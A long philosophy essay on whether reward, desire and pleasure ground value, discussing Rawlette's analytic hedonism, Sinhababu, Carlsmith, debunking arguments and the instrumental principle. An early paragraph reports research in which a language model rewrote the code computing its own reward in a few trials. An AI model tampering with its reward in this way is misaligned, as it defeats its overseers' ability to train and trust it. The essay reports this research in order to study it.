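They build on an old theory that animals try to keep various bodily quantities at a certain level, or setpoint. On this theory, a reward is whatever brings the animal closer to its setpoints. For example, suppose an animal is 3 units short of water and 4 units short of food. Its straight-line distance from its setpoints is 5 units (√(3² + 4²)). One unit of water would reduce this distance to about 4.47, a reward of about 0.53, and one unit of food would reduce it to about 4.24, a reward of about 0.76. Once the animal has eaten,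 the water will be worth more.

Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people also acquire setpoints for things like money, health and moral worth. The woman might have one for her friend's comfort. This explains why a reward can depend on a person's state, but it raises the same question, since something has to explain why she has that setpoint.

Rigoli (2026), in *On the origin of the reward function*, thinks that some rewards are innate and others are learned. Food and the avoidance of pain are innate, and there is some evidence that company and satisfying curiosity are too, since very young children everywhere seek them out. We acquire other rewards by association. In an experiment by Parkinson and colleagues, rats learned that a cue meant sugar water. The experimenters then paired the sugar water with a chemical that made the rats ill, so they no longer wanted it. The rats still pressed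 a lever that produced only the cue, because the cue had itself become a reward.

Rigoli also argues that people acquire new ends by imitating what they see others pursue. Both processes could have shaped the woman. She may have come to associate acts of kindness with her parents' smiles, and she may have seen her mother sit with a sick neighbour when she was small. If so, she now cares about dying people having company for its own sake, as the rats cared about the cue.

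A theory of what desire is needn't explain where particular desires come from, so the reward paradox doesn't refute Arpaly and Schroeder. It is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to base value on reward. The rats' cue led only to a drink that had made them sick, and it is hard to believe that getting the cue was good for them just because their brains still treated it as a reward. Most people think the woman's concern for her friend is different. But her concern and the rats' response to the cue may have come about in similar ways, so the difference must lie in what she cares about, or in what her caring does for her, and not in her reward system's response.

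In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward shapes how a trained agent makes decisions, but that the agent won't necessarily want reward. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the far right of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right. But in 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model on tasks that it could cheat at, then let it see the code that calculated its reward. The model rewrote the code to give itself more reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, although they had never trained it to do that. So training can apparently produce an agent that pursues its own reward signal, though this model did so very rarely.

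### Which comes first, pleasure or desire?

Morillo identified desire with pleasure, and Schroeder treated pleasure as an effect of the system that desire belongs to. Other philosophers, who don't rely on the brain, disagree about whether to explain desire in terms of pleasure or pleasure in terms of desire.

Heathwood (2006), in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, explains pleasure in terms of desire. He asks what makes the warmth of the sun, the smell of fresh bread and the pressure of a massage all pleasant. Like Sidgwick, he can't find a single feeling they share. He answers that in each case the person wants to be having the sensation. By "wants" he means only that she is in favour of it, which she can be while she is having it.

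Heathwood counts only intrinsic desires, which are desires for something for its own sake. If you clean a cut with alcohol, you may want to feel the sting because it's a sign that the alcohol is working, but the sting isn't pleasant, and you don't want it for its own sake. His theory also explains why pleasure and pain are opposites. Two sensations, such as two musical notes, aren't usually opposites, but wanting something to be so and wanting it not to be so are.

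Smithies objects to the broader view, which Heathwood has also defended, that being pleased about something is just wanting it to be so and believing that it is. He imagines Barbara watching an obscure sport she once loved. She wants to keep watching, and asks the barman not to change the channel, but she is depressed and feels completely numb. She has what she wants and knows it, but feels no pleasure. Heathwood might say that Barbara wants to watch only because she hopes to start enjoying it, so her desire isn't intrinsic. But we could change the story so that she wants to watch for its own sake, and depression could presumably still leave her numb.

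In *Pleasure and Desire*, which introduces his own theory, Peter Carruthers also doubts that anyone can desire something she already knows she has. Someone who has just finished a boring job is pleased to have finished, but she doesn't want to go on finishing it. Heathwood can reasonably reply that being in favour of something isn't the same as wanting more of it, though this stretches the ordinary meaning of "desire".

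Smithies and Carruthers both think that pleasure comes first. Smithies adds that a desire can show itself as displeasure when you imagine it unfulfilled, as well as pleasure when you imagine it fulfilled. The woman at the bedside, for example, may find nothing pleasant about imagining herself in that room, but it pains her to imagine her friend alone there.

Smithies talks about what we imagine rather than how we feel when we get what we want, because we can want something that would never please us. His character Charlotte wants to watch the same sport, but only as long as she doesn't know whether she will ever get the chance. If she found out that she would, she would lose interest, so watching it would never please her. She can also know that she wants to watch it without knowing how she would feel if she got the chance, because she can imagine the game and notice that the idea appeals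 to her.

Carruthers thinks something like this happens whenever we decide what to do. We picture the outcome of an action, brain networks respond to the picture with some pleasure or displeasure, and this response becomes part of how we represent the outcome. He thinks pleasure represents adaptive value, which is roughly how useful a thing is for survival and reproduction. If he is right, pleasure represents a kind of value that biologists can study, but it isn't obvious why that kind should matter to ethics.

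The evidence about wanting and liking is a problem for this approach. An addict who craves a drug he no longer enjoys seems to want it without pleasure. Smithies could reply that the addict may still enjoy *imagining* the drug, even if he doesn't enjoy taking it. That is possible, but much less likely in the case of the man looking for granules he knows aren't cocaine. Smithies may have to say that this man, like the man with the radios, is in the grip of an urge and doesn't desire the granules at all.

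Whether desire explains pleasure or pleasure explains desire matters to anyone who wants to base value on pleasure. Heathwood says that, on his theory, a form of hedonism about value is a version of the view that value depends on desire. The man's burn would then be bad because he wants not to feel it, and someone else could in principle have the same sensation and not mind. If Smithies is right that pleasure can't be reduced to desire, pleasure could be good in its own right, and the things we desire might get their appeal from it. Attending closely to the sensation of a burn wouldn't settle this, because on Heathwood's theory the man's dislike is a response to the sensation and not a part of it.

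## Does experience itself show that pleasure is good?

A man who burns his hand on a stove seems to notice that his pain is bad without having to work it out, much as he might notice that the stove's ring is red. The American philosopher Sharon Hewitt Rawlette thinks he really does notice it. On her view, goodness and badness are qualities that people find in their own experience, so ethics can start from observation, as the sciences do.

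If Rawlette is right, a reward theorist needn't argue that pleasure is good because it moves people, an argument that always had trouble with the addicts on the floor. She could also explain how anyone knows that pain is bad, which would close the epistemic gap.

### Rawlette's analytic hedonism

Philosophers call a statement analytic if it is true by definition, and Rawlette calls her view analytic hedonism. She first worked it out in her doctoral dissertation, under an earlier surname. There Hewitt (2008), in *Normative Qualia and a Robust Moral Realism*, sets out to answer two questions that she thinks other believers in objective value have left open. One is what makes our concept of goodness apply to some things and not to others. The other is how we can know which things those are. Her argument goes roughly like this:

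1. All pleasant experiences share a felt quality that we can describe accurately only as "good", and all unpleasant ones share a felt quality that we can describe accurately only as "bad".
2. Our concepts of intrinsic goodness and badness come from these two qualities.
3. So it is true by definition that an experience with the first quality is intrinsically good and an experience with the second is intrinsically bad.
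4. People observe these qualities in their own experience.
5. So people observe facts about value.

In support of line 1, Rawlette imagines a scientist listing every quality in human experience. After recording the colours, sounds and smells, the scientist has two qualities left. She finds that she can describe one only as "good" or "positive" and the other only as "bad" or "negative". These words describe what the experiences are like and also evaluate them. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Sharon Hewitt Rawlette on why pleasure and pain are the only things*, Rawlette says that what you experience when you feel pleasure *is* the quality of intrinsic goodness. On her view, the feeling isn't a sign of some further goodness.

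Sidgwick couldn't find any such shared feeling, but Rawlette answers him with scientific evidence. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp reported that grief and loneliness involve some of the same nerve pathways that make physical pain hurt, and opiates that relieve pain also calm young animals separated from their mothers. Michel Cabanac found that people can rate very different pleasures and displeasures on a single scale, and that they then tend to choose whatever gives them the highest total. These findings make a common quality more plausible, but the ratings are weak evidence for it, because people can compare things on a single scale without those things sharing a quality, as they do when they put prices on a haircut and a bicycle.

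In support of line 2, Rawlette says that a creature that had never felt anything pleasant or unpleasant might still want some things and avoid others, but it would have no idea what it means for something to *justify* its wants.

Rawlette's view implies that a torturer's pleasure is as good in itself as the pleasure of someone nursing an injured bird, provided the two feel equally good. She accepts this. She thinks that enjoying torture is one of the worst traits a person can have, because of what it does to everyone else, but that this doesn't change the feeling itself.

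### Can a pleasure fail to be good?

Moore would object that people who understand the words "pleasure" and "good" can still wonder whether pleasure is good. Hewitt thinks the question feels open for two reasons. People often use "good" to mean good all things considered, which depends on consequences, and we can't learn a pleasure's consequences from a definition. People also mistake the goodness or badness they associate with a pleasure for a property of the pleasure itself. For example, someone who thinks of a spectator enjoying a bullfight will have trouble ignoring the bull's suffering.

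The American philosopher Allan Gibbard made a similar objection in 2003. He argued that if "pleasant" and "good" meant the same thing, "not all that is pleasant is good" would be as incoherent as "not all that is pleasant is pleasant", but the first statement makes sense.

Rawlette replies that her definition is about *intrinsic* goodness, and that Gibbard's sentence makes sense because it can mean that some pleasures do harm. She proposes a different sentence: "Pleasant feelings are intrinsically bad in every way." She thinks that if someone said this in earnest, we would begin to doubt that he meant what the rest of us mean by "pleasant."

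We probably would, but this sentence is stronger than it needs to be. To deny Rawlette's definition, a critic only has to say that some pleasure isn't intrinsically good in *any* way, which is much less strange. Moore said this about cruel pleasures. Nihilists, who think that nothing is good or bad, say it about all pleasures, and they don't seem to have misunderstood the word "pleasant". They may be wrong, but their mistake would be like thinking the earth is flat, rather than like thinking a bachelor can have a wife.

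### Sinhababu on introspection

Neil Sinhababu, in *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, reaches a similar conclusion without starting from a definition. He offers two arguments, and the first is about how people come to have moral beliefs:

1. A way of forming beliefs is reliable to the extent that the beliefs are true.
2. Introspection, or looking inward to see what an experience is like, is reliable, and it leads people to believe that pleasure is good.
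3. No other way of forming moral beliefs is reliable, unless it starts from moral beliefs that are already true.
4. So pleasure is probably the only good thing.

If 954 of 1,000 beliefs formed in a certain way are true, and we know nothing else about the next one, we should be 95.4% confident in it. We can't check moral beliefs this way without assuming that we already know which are true. So Sinhababu checks how reliable introspection is on other subjects. By introspection we believe, for example, that experiences of sound have volume, and this is true even when we dream the sound. He compares himself to Galileo, who had seen that his telescope was accurate for distant things on earth and therefore trusted it for the moons of Jupiter.

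He supports line 3 by pointing out how much people have disagreed about morality. In the Old Testament, God commands the Israelites to leave nothing alive that breathes in the cities of the Hittites and five other peoples, and many later societies were proud of their massacres. If half of humanity thinks genocide is sometimes right and the other half thinks it never is, many people are wrong and reached their view through a faulty way of thinking.

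The comparison with Galileo is less helpful than it looks, because a critic doubts that introspection could show that something is *good*. Everyone could agree that a good enough telescope might show Jupiter's moons, if it had any. When you listen to a neighbour's radio, you can tell by introspection that the sound has volume. You may also come to believe that it is too loud, but that is a judgment about the volume, not another thing you hear. If "pleasure is good" is a judgment of this kind, introspection's reliability about volume doesn't show that it is reliable about goodness. People have also disagreed about whether pleasure is good, as Hume's monks did when they valued fasting and penance. Sinhababu says that any culture that contradicted introspection here would be wrong, but he is entitled to say so only if introspection reveals goodness.

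### From "should please everyone" to pleasure

Sinhababu sees this objection coming and answers it with his second argument:

1. Something is good exactly when it should please every possible moral perceiver.
2. Something should please a perceiver exactly when it makes her pleasure accurate.
3. Something makes every possible moral perceiver's pleasure accurate exactly when it is pleasure.
4. So goodness is pleasure.

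A moral perceiver is any being, including a fictional one such as Tolkien's hobbits, that could have feelings such as hope, guilt or horror and take them to represent how things really are. Line 1 is meant to capture the idea that morality is the same for all moral perceivers. On this account, calling an event good means saying that everyone should be pleased about it, and calling an action wrong means saying that anyone who did it should feel guilty.

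Most philosophers would explain moral words by how people should act, not by how they should feel. Sinhababu thinks this gets human psychology wrong, because moral beliefs don't motivate people by themselves. Many people eat meat while believing they shouldn't. Men who thought it wrong to be attracted to other men have failed to change whom they desire, even with religious conviction and social pressure to help them.

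The "should" in line 2 means that an experience should match what is there, as when we say that someone looking at a triangle should see a triangle. He says that feelings also represent things, so they should match too.

If a feeling of pleasure matched whatever usually causes it, it would match different things in different beings, and morality wouldn't be universal. Sinhababu therefore looks at representations that are accurate because they share something with what they represent. A quotation is accurate if it repeats the words someone said, and "vroom vroom" is accurate if it sounds like a car. If pleasure is accurate in this way, then anyone's pleasure is accurate about other pleasure, whatever she was brought up to enjoy. Horror at a stranger's agony is then accurate because both contain displeasure, while a sadist's delight in the same agony is a mistake.

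The argument is ingenious but rests heavily on sameness, and many accurate representations don't resemble what they represent. The word "agony" isn't painful, for example, and a weather report of minus ten isn't cold. Sinhababu chooses sameness because it gives the same answer for all beings, but someone who isn't already convinced that morality is universal could decide that it isn't.

Sameness also gives odd results. The woman at the bedside hopes that her friend will stop hurting and fall into a dreamless sleep. Her hope is pleasant, but a dreamless sleep isn't, so the hope seems inaccurate. Sinhababu could reply that pleasure and displeasure lie on one scale, and that the sleep is higher on it than the pain. That is fair, but then the hope matches an improvement rather than a pleasure, which is a much looser match than the one between a quotation and the words it quotes.

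Sinhababu says that accuracy is a non-normative relation we can observe in nature, and his argument requires this if he is to find morality in nature. But then "you should be horrified by her pain" means only that horror would match her pain. A cold-hearted visitor could agree that his feelings don't match hers and see no reason to change them.

Each argument is supposed to answer an objection to the other. If a critic says that things other than pleasure are good, the first argument implies that he formed this belief unreliably. If he says that introspection can't detect value, the second implies that value is pleasure, which introspection can detect. This defense works for someone who already finds one of the arguments fairly convincing. But a critic may think that introspection shows only how pleasure feels, and that accurate feelings aren't the same as feelings one ought to have. He then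 has no reason to accept either argument.

### Carlsmith's dilemma

Rawlette and Sinhababu both rely on our knowledge of our own feelings. In *Against meta-ethical hedonism*, Joe Carlsmith argues that this knowledge can't support the conclusion hedonists draw from it. He objects to the argument that we know the value of pleasure in a special way that isn't open to the usual doubts about objective value, and that we should therefore believe only in the value of pleasure.

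This special way of knowing is called direct acquaintance, the supposedly unmediated knowledge we have of how our own experiences feel. A tomato may not really be red, but it is hard to see how someone could be wrong that it *looks* red to her. Even this is open to doubt, since a man who expects a burn may briefly mistake a cold touch for a hot one. But Carlsmith is willing to grant that direct acquaintance exists and that pleasure has its own distinctive feel. He then asks whether goodness is a natural property. By "natural" he means anything we can describe without evaluating it, so feelings are natural even if they turn out not to be physical.

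Suppose first that goodness is a non-natural property, something over and above how pleasure feels. Non-naturalists usually hold that such properties have no effects. If so, our beliefs would be the same even if eating bricks were good instead of pleasure, or if nothing were good. Direct acquaintance with pleasure doesn't help, because it acquaints us only with the feeling, which is natural.

A hedonist might insist that anyone acquainted with pleasure is acquainted with all of its properties, including its goodness, just as someone acquainted with her experience of yellow can tell that it is bright. Carlsmith replies that brightness is part of how yellow looks, whereas goodness, if it is non-natural, isn't part of how anything feels. The hedonist could instead claim to know about goodness through rational intuition, the power to grasp such truths directly. But other people can claim the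 same power, and someone might intuit that it is wrong to force a neighbour into a life of greater pleasure that she has firmly refused.

Someone could also claim that introspection detects facts about value that lie outside the natural world. Those facts would then have to influence the physical process of speech when people report what they find, and scientists have found no sign of that.

If goodness *is* natural, knowing about it is no longer mysterious, because we can look for it once we know which natural property it is. But we still have to find that out. Rawlette says that goodness is pleasantness by definition. As Carlsmith reconstructs her view, a person starts life with no concept of goodness. She has a warm bath and eats a biscuit, and she forms a concept of the way they both feel, as she forms a concept of red when she first sees it. That is her concept of goodness. Later she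 applies it to honesty and freedom, which on this view is a mistake, like thinking that the redness in her mind is in the tomato.

If Rawlette's definition is correct, we are directly acquainted with the goodness of pleasure. But this only means that we are acquainted with its pleasantness, which nobody denied. The argument depends on the definition, and we aren't directly acquainted with the truth of a definition. Carlsmith imagines a man who is as sure that it's wrong to override his neighbour's will as he is that his hot bath is good. A hedonist tells him to keep the second belief and drop the first, because he is acquainted with the bath. When he asks why that matters, she has to tell him that goodness just *is* pleasantness, and when he asks why he should believe that, she can only refer him to a chapter of Rawlette's book.

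The same goes for other naturalists. Some say that "good" refers to whatever property regulates our use of the word. If they are right, we need to study how people use the word, and we can't do that by attending to a pleasant experience such as a warm bath.

The second half of this dilemma is less of a problem for Rawlette than for most. She has always said that her definition needs a defence, and Carlsmith acknowledges that she may not share his target's aim. So he hasn't shown that she is wrong. But her view was attractive because it said we could *observe* value, and if Carlsmith is right, observation can't tell us that what she observes is value. Her case depends on lines 1 and 2 of her argument, about how we have to describe pleasure and where our concept of goodness comes from.

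Carlsmith has some sympathy for the thought that consciousness and value belong together. If feelings aren't physical, it is hard to explain how they could make anyone say "ouch". People who think non-physical feelings do this must suppose there is an explanation, even if nobody knows it. Perhaps the same unknown explanation would also cover how we know about non-natural goodness. He calls this the mystery view. But it wouldn't help hedonists in particular, because it would equally allow us to know that some acts are wrong whatever pleasure they bring.

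### What does "feels good" mean?

Carlsmith invents a conversation between a hedonist and a nihilist. The nihilist agrees that pleasure feels good, and that he can't be mistaken about how it feels. The hedonist concludes that the nihilist can't be mistaken that pleasure is good. But when the nihilist said that pleasure *feels* good, he was describing it, not saying that it is good.

We can test whether the word "good" has changed its meaning by replacing it where it first appears. Let Q be the way warm baths and biscuits feel. "Pleasure feels good, so there is reason to seek it" sounds like an obvious inference, but "Pleasure has Q, so there is reason to seek it" doesn't. The nihilist would say that both premises state the same fact. If he is right, the first version sounds better only because of the word "good".

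Rawlette would say that "Q" leaves something out, because the scientist in her example couldn't describe the quality without evaluating it. But that scientist couldn't have described red to a blind person either, except by calling it "red". A quality that we can't describe in other terms may be basic without being an evaluation.

We may also be able to describe the quality in other terms. According to Barlassina and Hayward, an experience feels bad because it has the content of a command to have less of that very experience. If so, the scientist could put this command in her list without using the word "bad", and we could still ask whether we ought to obey it.

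They also doubt that a bare felt quality could make sense of what people do. If someone asks why you treated a stick as straight, you can say that it looked straight, but saying that you were having felt quality number five would not answer the question. Rawlette has a good response, which is that "because it felt awful" is a clear answer to why the man ran his hand under the tap. But it is clear partly because "awful" sounds like an evaluation, so we still need to know what the word means.

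Another way to keep the meaning fixed is to build value into the definition of pleasure. Olivier Massin's *On pleasures* defines a pleasure as a mental episode with a certain kind of value, namely being good, for its own sake, for the person who has it. Every pleasure is then good by definition, but a nihilist can deny that anyone has ever had one. The definition also covers only what is good *for* someone, so a reward theorist who adopted it would get no further than step 2 of her argument.

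I think Rawlette's best reply is to ask the nihilist, who says that agony feels bad but isn't bad, what he believes is missing. He must have some idea of what it would be like for agony to be bad, and she can ask where he got it. He might say that if agony were bad, there would be a reason to avoid it for its own sake. She can then ask for an example of something that gives us such a reason, and the obvious example is agony. The man at the stove doesn't detect a neutral quality and then wonder whether to mind it. If experiences like his didn't teach us what it is for something to be bad in itself, perhaps nothing could, and the nihilist's denial would have no content.

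This reply challenges the assumption behind the accusation that she has switched meanings, which is that "feels bad" and "is bad" were ever separate. But it moves too quickly from how we acquire a concept to what the concept is about. Children learn about numbers by counting on their fingers, but that doesn't make numbers fingers. People might also have learned what badness is from being told off, or from being asked for their reasons. It is hard to tell by introspection how you acquired a concept, as the man in Carlsmith's example complains. Rawlette has a good case that pain is our clearest example of something bad, but it is a much bigger claim that being bad in itself and feeling bad are the same thing by definition.

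A hedonist could make a weaker claim. In *Hedonic Value*, Stuart Rachels argues that severe pain gives the person who has it *evidence* that it is bad in some way. Evidence needn't be conclusive, and what is the case can be evidence for what ought to be the case without logically implying it. On this view, the man at the stove is a little like someone who believes that a tomato is red because it looks red. Rachels doesn't need Rawlette's definition, so Gibbard's test doesn't threaten his argument. But many other things, such as betrayal, also strike people as bad. If a hedonist counts the fact that pain seems bad as evidence that it is bad, she has to explain why she doesn't do the same for betrayal.

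### Pain that people don't mind

Some philosophers reverse Rawlette's explanation and hold that pain is bad because of our attitude to it. Sharon Street describes pain as a sensation that a creature takes, without reflection, to count in favour of doing whatever would stop it, and she thinks this attitude is what makes pain bad. Christine Korsgaard observes that pain is less horrible if you can stop fighting it, which is why it helps to lie down or take a tranquilliser. She says the sensations stay the same, so the painfulness of pain can't lie in the sensations alone.

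Rawlette partly agrees. She thinks pain usually combines a bodily sensation, which may be sharp or throbbing and seems to be in a particular place, with a feeling of badness. Doctors know of cases where the sensation occurs without the feeling of badness. Some patients on morphine, and some who have had a lobotomy, say they can still feel their pain but it no longer bothers them. Certain brain injuries have a similar effect, called pain asymbolia.

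Everyone agrees that these patients have lost something, which Street would call an attitude and Rawlette calls a feeling. The patients' reports fit both descriptions, so Rawlette tries to rule out the alternatives. The missing component can't be avoidance behaviour, because people sometimes pull away by reflex without any conscious pain. It can't be a plan to avoid the sensation, because newborn babies feel pain and can't make plans. It can't be bodily arousal either, because in a 1962 experiment an injection of adrenaline didn't by itself put people in a good or bad mood. Their mood depended on whether the situation was cheerful or irritating.

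These points count against some crude theories, but not clearly against Street's. Taking a sensation as something to be stopped is different from pulling away or making a plan. A baby might have a simple form of this attitude.

Rawlette's most striking evidence comes from Paul Brand, a doctor who worked with leprosy patients. Leprosy destroys feeling in the hands and feet, so patients injure themselves without noticing. Brand made gloves and socks with pressure sensors that warned patients when they were injuring themselves. The patients understood the warnings but carried on, even though they could lose a finger. A colleague told Brand that the signal would have to hurt. So the team tried a system that caused pain in a part of the body that still had feeling, and the patients switched it off.

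Rawlette concludes that a warning has to be both felt and motivating in itself, and that the badness of pain is both. The gloves do show that information alone moves people very little. But a signal can motivate without being bad, as the addicts' cravings showed for wanting, so the gloves are evidence for step 1 of the argument from reward and not for step 2. The patients also got rid of the pain rather than the danger, which is what we would expect if Barlassina and Hayward are right that pain commands us to have less *pain*.

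A better reply to Street and Korsgaard starts from how people explain their own dislikes. Barlassina and Hayward describe Zoe, who has sprained her ankle and takes a painkiller. Zoe dislikes the sensation in her ankle because it feels bad, so her dislike isn't arbitrary. If her dislike were what made the sensation unpleasant, nothing would explain why she dislikes it. Rachels also holds that the unpleasantness belongs to the experience itself and doesn't result from any dislike or motive.

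Leonard Katz, in *Hedonic Reasons as Ultimately Justifying and the Relevance of Neuroscience*, adds that in one sense of "liking", liking an experience is just the pleasure of it. In that sense, nobody can have a pleasure they don't like, and there is no separate attitude for the pleasure's value to depend on. He also points out that a good mood may not be about anything, whereas a desire is always for something.

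Katz describes someone so depressed that she has lost every desire that treatment would serve. If all her reasons came from her desires, she would have no reason to accept a treatment that works. This seems wrong, because her misery itself is a reason to accept it. Street can reply that the woman may still mind her misery even if she can't bring herself to want anything, and that minding it is the kind of attitude on which Street bases reasons. The example is a stronger objection to views that base reasons only on what an agent is motivated to do.

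The two sides will nearly always agree about which pains are bad, because people nearly always mind the feeling Rawlette describes. They would disagree about someone who felt it at full strength and sincerely welcomed it for its own sake. It is hard to imagine such a person without imagining that the feeling has stopped being awful, and each side can claim that as support.

### Would we think so anyway?

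Natural selection could explain why people think pain is bad even if it isn't. It favoured animals that found burns punishing, so we would probably hate burns and believe they are bad whether or not badness exists.

This is an evolutionary debunking argument. According to Katia Vavova in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, the premise of such an argument is that someone believes what she does just because she evolved to, and the conclusion is that she isn't justified in believing it. These arguments usually target the view that things are valuable whether or not anyone values them. According to Koon (2021) in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, Street and Richard Joyce have used them to argue that if there are moral truths independent of our minds, our moral beliefs are systematically unjustified.

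Some hedonists have hoped to use debunking arguments only against their rivals. Bramble (2017), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain*, discusses one such attempt, by Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer. They think that evolution undermines the belief that we should put ourselves and our families first, but not the principle of impartial concern for everyone. Unless suffering is bad, however, that principle gives us no reason to relieve it, and hating pain was at least as useful to our ancestors as loving their children. If usefulness discredits the belief that we should put our families first, it is hard to see why it doesn't also discredit the belief that pain is bad.

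Katz, replying to Joyce, argues that the value of pleasure and pain may survive even if much of morality doesn't. One common way to debunk a moral judgment is to say that people have mistaken their own feelings for a feature of the outside world, as when someone disgusted by a harmless act calls it wicked. One of Katz's points is that a man who judges his own agony to be bad can't be making that mistake, because he is judging the feeling itself.

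Katz also offers a different evolutionary explanation. Pleasure and suffering are fairly good guides to how an animal's body is doing. Young mammals show what they feel, and their parents use these signs to keep them fed and warm. Adults of social species seem to use many of the same brain mechanisms to recognise their own emotions and others'. So evolution may have made us good at perceiving pleasure and suffering, and if pleasure really is good and suffering really is bad, we may be perceiving that too.

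Joyce can accept most of this account. A man's pain may be a good guide to the damage to his hand, but damage is not the same thing as badness, and an animal could learn all about damage without ever detecting badness. Pleasure and pain are also misleading fairly often. Sugar, for example, tastes just as nice to someone with diabetes.

Joyce's side can also appeal to simplicity. If natural selection explains why we believe that pain is bad, we don't need to suppose that badness exists. Katz's most important reply is that a certain brain state, the experience of agony and the badness of agony may be one thing that we think about in three ways. In that case, someone who believes in badness isn't supposing that anything exists beyond what Joyce already accepts.

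If that is true, the debunking argument fails in the case of pain. The way the man's burn feels makes it bad and also makes him believe it is bad, so his belief is caused by the fact it is about. Evolution gave him the ability to feel pain, but that alone doesn't make the ability unreliable, since evolution also gave him eyesight. If badness is instead something beyond the feeling, he would hold the same belief without it, and Joyce's challenge is as serious for pain as it is for fairness or loyalty.

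So a hedonist can answer Joyce only if she has already shown that the badness of pain is just how it feels. This also affects Sinhababu, who uses debunking arguments to rule out every source of moral belief except introspection. He can make that exception only if we can detect goodness through introspection.

Katz doesn't claim to have proved that it is. He admits that he may only be replacing one evolutionary just-so story with another, and he thinks an informed decision must wait until scientists better understand how thought, feeling and motivation fit together. Brain research might well support Rawlette's claim that all unpleasant experiences have a feeling in common, and it might also show that this feeling is distinct from the urge to make it stop. Joyce could accept both results, but he would still say that the man at the stove was bound to find his pain bad, and would have found it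 just as bad even if nothing were actually bad.

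## Can an agent's own aims supply an "ought"?

The man with his hand on the stove wants the pain to stop, and it will stop only if he moves his hand, so he ought to move it. Hardly anyone would dispute this, and we can agree to it without settling whether introspection reveals value. The reasoning starts from something he wants and ends with something he ought to do. If it works, a reward theorist can get an "ought" from what moves people without first showing that pain is bad.

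### The missing premise

Written out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. The man wants the pain to stop.
2. The pain will stop only if he moves his hand.
3. So he ought to move his hand.

This argument isn't valid, because lines 1 and 2 could both be true of a man who keeps his hand where it is, and they don't imply that he is making a mistake. It needs a bridge principle, which philosophers call the instrumental principle: if you want an end, you ought to take the necessary means to it. With that premise added, line 3 follows.

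Put like this, however, the principle seems false. Way points out in *Instrumental Rationality* that the means to an end can be wicked or crazy, and then it isn't true that you ought to take them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives the example of a madman who, according to the principle, ought to press a certain button because he wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows that he has to press it to do so.

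Many philosophers therefore prefer a requirement to take the means *or drop the end*. They also usually talk about intending an end rather than wanting it, since a man can want a cigarette and stay indoors without any inconsistency. The two versions differ in what "ought" applies to:

- **Narrow scope:** If you intend an end and believe that a means is necessary, you ought to intend the means.
- **Wide scope:** You ought to make sure that, if you intend an end and believe that a means is necessary, you intend the means.

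The madman can satisfy the wide-scope version by giving up his plan. A student who intends to pass a test, believes she will pass only if she studies, and doesn't intend to study can satisfy it in three ways. She can start studying, stop trying to pass, or stop believing that she needs to study. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* reports an objection to treating these solutions alike, because talking herself into thinking that she will pass anyway seems worse than giving up on the test. Defenders of the wide-scope version can reply that a student who does this breaks a separate rule, which is to believe what the evidence supports.

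The wide-scope version is more plausible, but it implies only that the man ought to avoid intending to stop the pain while believing that he must move his hand to do so and not intending to move it. It doesn't imply that he ought to move his hand, even if he can't help wanting the pain to stop and so has no other option left. The madman may also be unable to help his obsession, but we don't conclude that he ought to press the button.

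The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the question of whether a person's attitudes and actions fit together from the question of what he ought to do. The madman's attitudes and actions fit together when he presses the button. We need a different principle to conclude what he ought to do, such as that if you *ought* to achieve an end, you ought to take the necessary means to it. Even this principle may have exceptions. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's Professor Procrastinate ought to review a book and can do so only if he accepts the commission. But if he accepts, he will almost certainly never write the review, so perhaps he ought to decline. In any case, the principle applies to the man at the stove only if we have already established that he ought to stop the pain.

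### Reasons that come from desires

A reward theorist could make the weaker claim that wanting something gives a person *some* reason to pursue it, though other reasons may outweigh that one. According to desire-based theories, all normative reasons come from desires. The philosopher Bernard Williams defended the best-known version. On his view, you have a reason to do something only if you could come to want to do it by deliberating well, starting from what you already care about. Deliberating well includes getting the facts right, so if you want a gin and tonic but the bottle in front of you contains petrol, you have no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, even if you believe it is gin.

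Mark Schroeder (not Timothy Schroeder of the reward theory of desire) developed another version in *Slaves of the Passions* (2007). In his example, Ronnie loves dancing and Bradley can't stand it. The fact that there will be dancing at a party is a reason for Ronnie to go, because it helps explain why going would promote something he wants. It isn't a reason of this kind for Bradley.

Theories like this seem to produce too many reasons. Suppose you want to improve a college's policy and can do so only by killing an old don who vetoes every change. Many people would deny that you have any reason at all to kill him. Schroeder's kind of answer is that you do have a reason, but one so weak that it is odd to mention. This is harder to say about the madman, who wants a war more than anything else. If all reasons come from desires, then whatever outweighs his reason to press the button must also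 come from his desires. Schroeder denies that stronger desires always give weightier reasons, but then he needs to explain what gives a reason its weight.

Heathwood's *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons, Pleasure, and Welfare* sets out the main arguments for basing reasons on desires. Williams thought that people must sometimes be able to act for the reasons they have, which seems impossible if a reason could fail to motivate someone at all even after he had thought it through. Desires also seem a good source of normative force for a naturalist, because a desire inclines us to act, whereas the fact that an act would increase knowledge seems inert by itself.

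But not every pull has authority. Heathwood notes that gravity pulls too, and nobody thinks that a falling man ought to fall. Unlike gravity, a desire leaves a person some freedom to resist. Still, the addicts looking for cocaine among white granules feel a strong pull, and it is hard to see why that gives them a reason to keep looking.

The arbitrariness argument supports this point. You might want to do X because it leads to Y, want Y because it leads to Z, and want Z for its own sake. If you can say what is good about Z, then that is your reason, rather than your desire for Z. If you can't, all your reasons for acting rest on a desire that you have no reason to have. Derek Parfit said that such theories are "built on sand". Defenders can reply that explanations have to stop somewhere, and that stopping at "it's just good" is no better. But there does seem to be more to say about the man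 at the stove than that he happens to want relief, since he wants it because of how the burn feels.

### Korsgaard's objection

Many followers of Hume accept the instrumental principle, that you ought to take the means to your ends, while doubting every other "ought". Following it seems to require only desires and knowledge of causes. Christine Korsgaard objects in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* that the principle is itself a claim about what people ought to do, so it needs justification as much as any moral principle does.

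Adding another desire doesn't supply an "ought". Suppose the man at the stove also wants to take the means to his ends. That gives him one more end, and he would need the instrumental principle again to get from this end to anything he ought to do.

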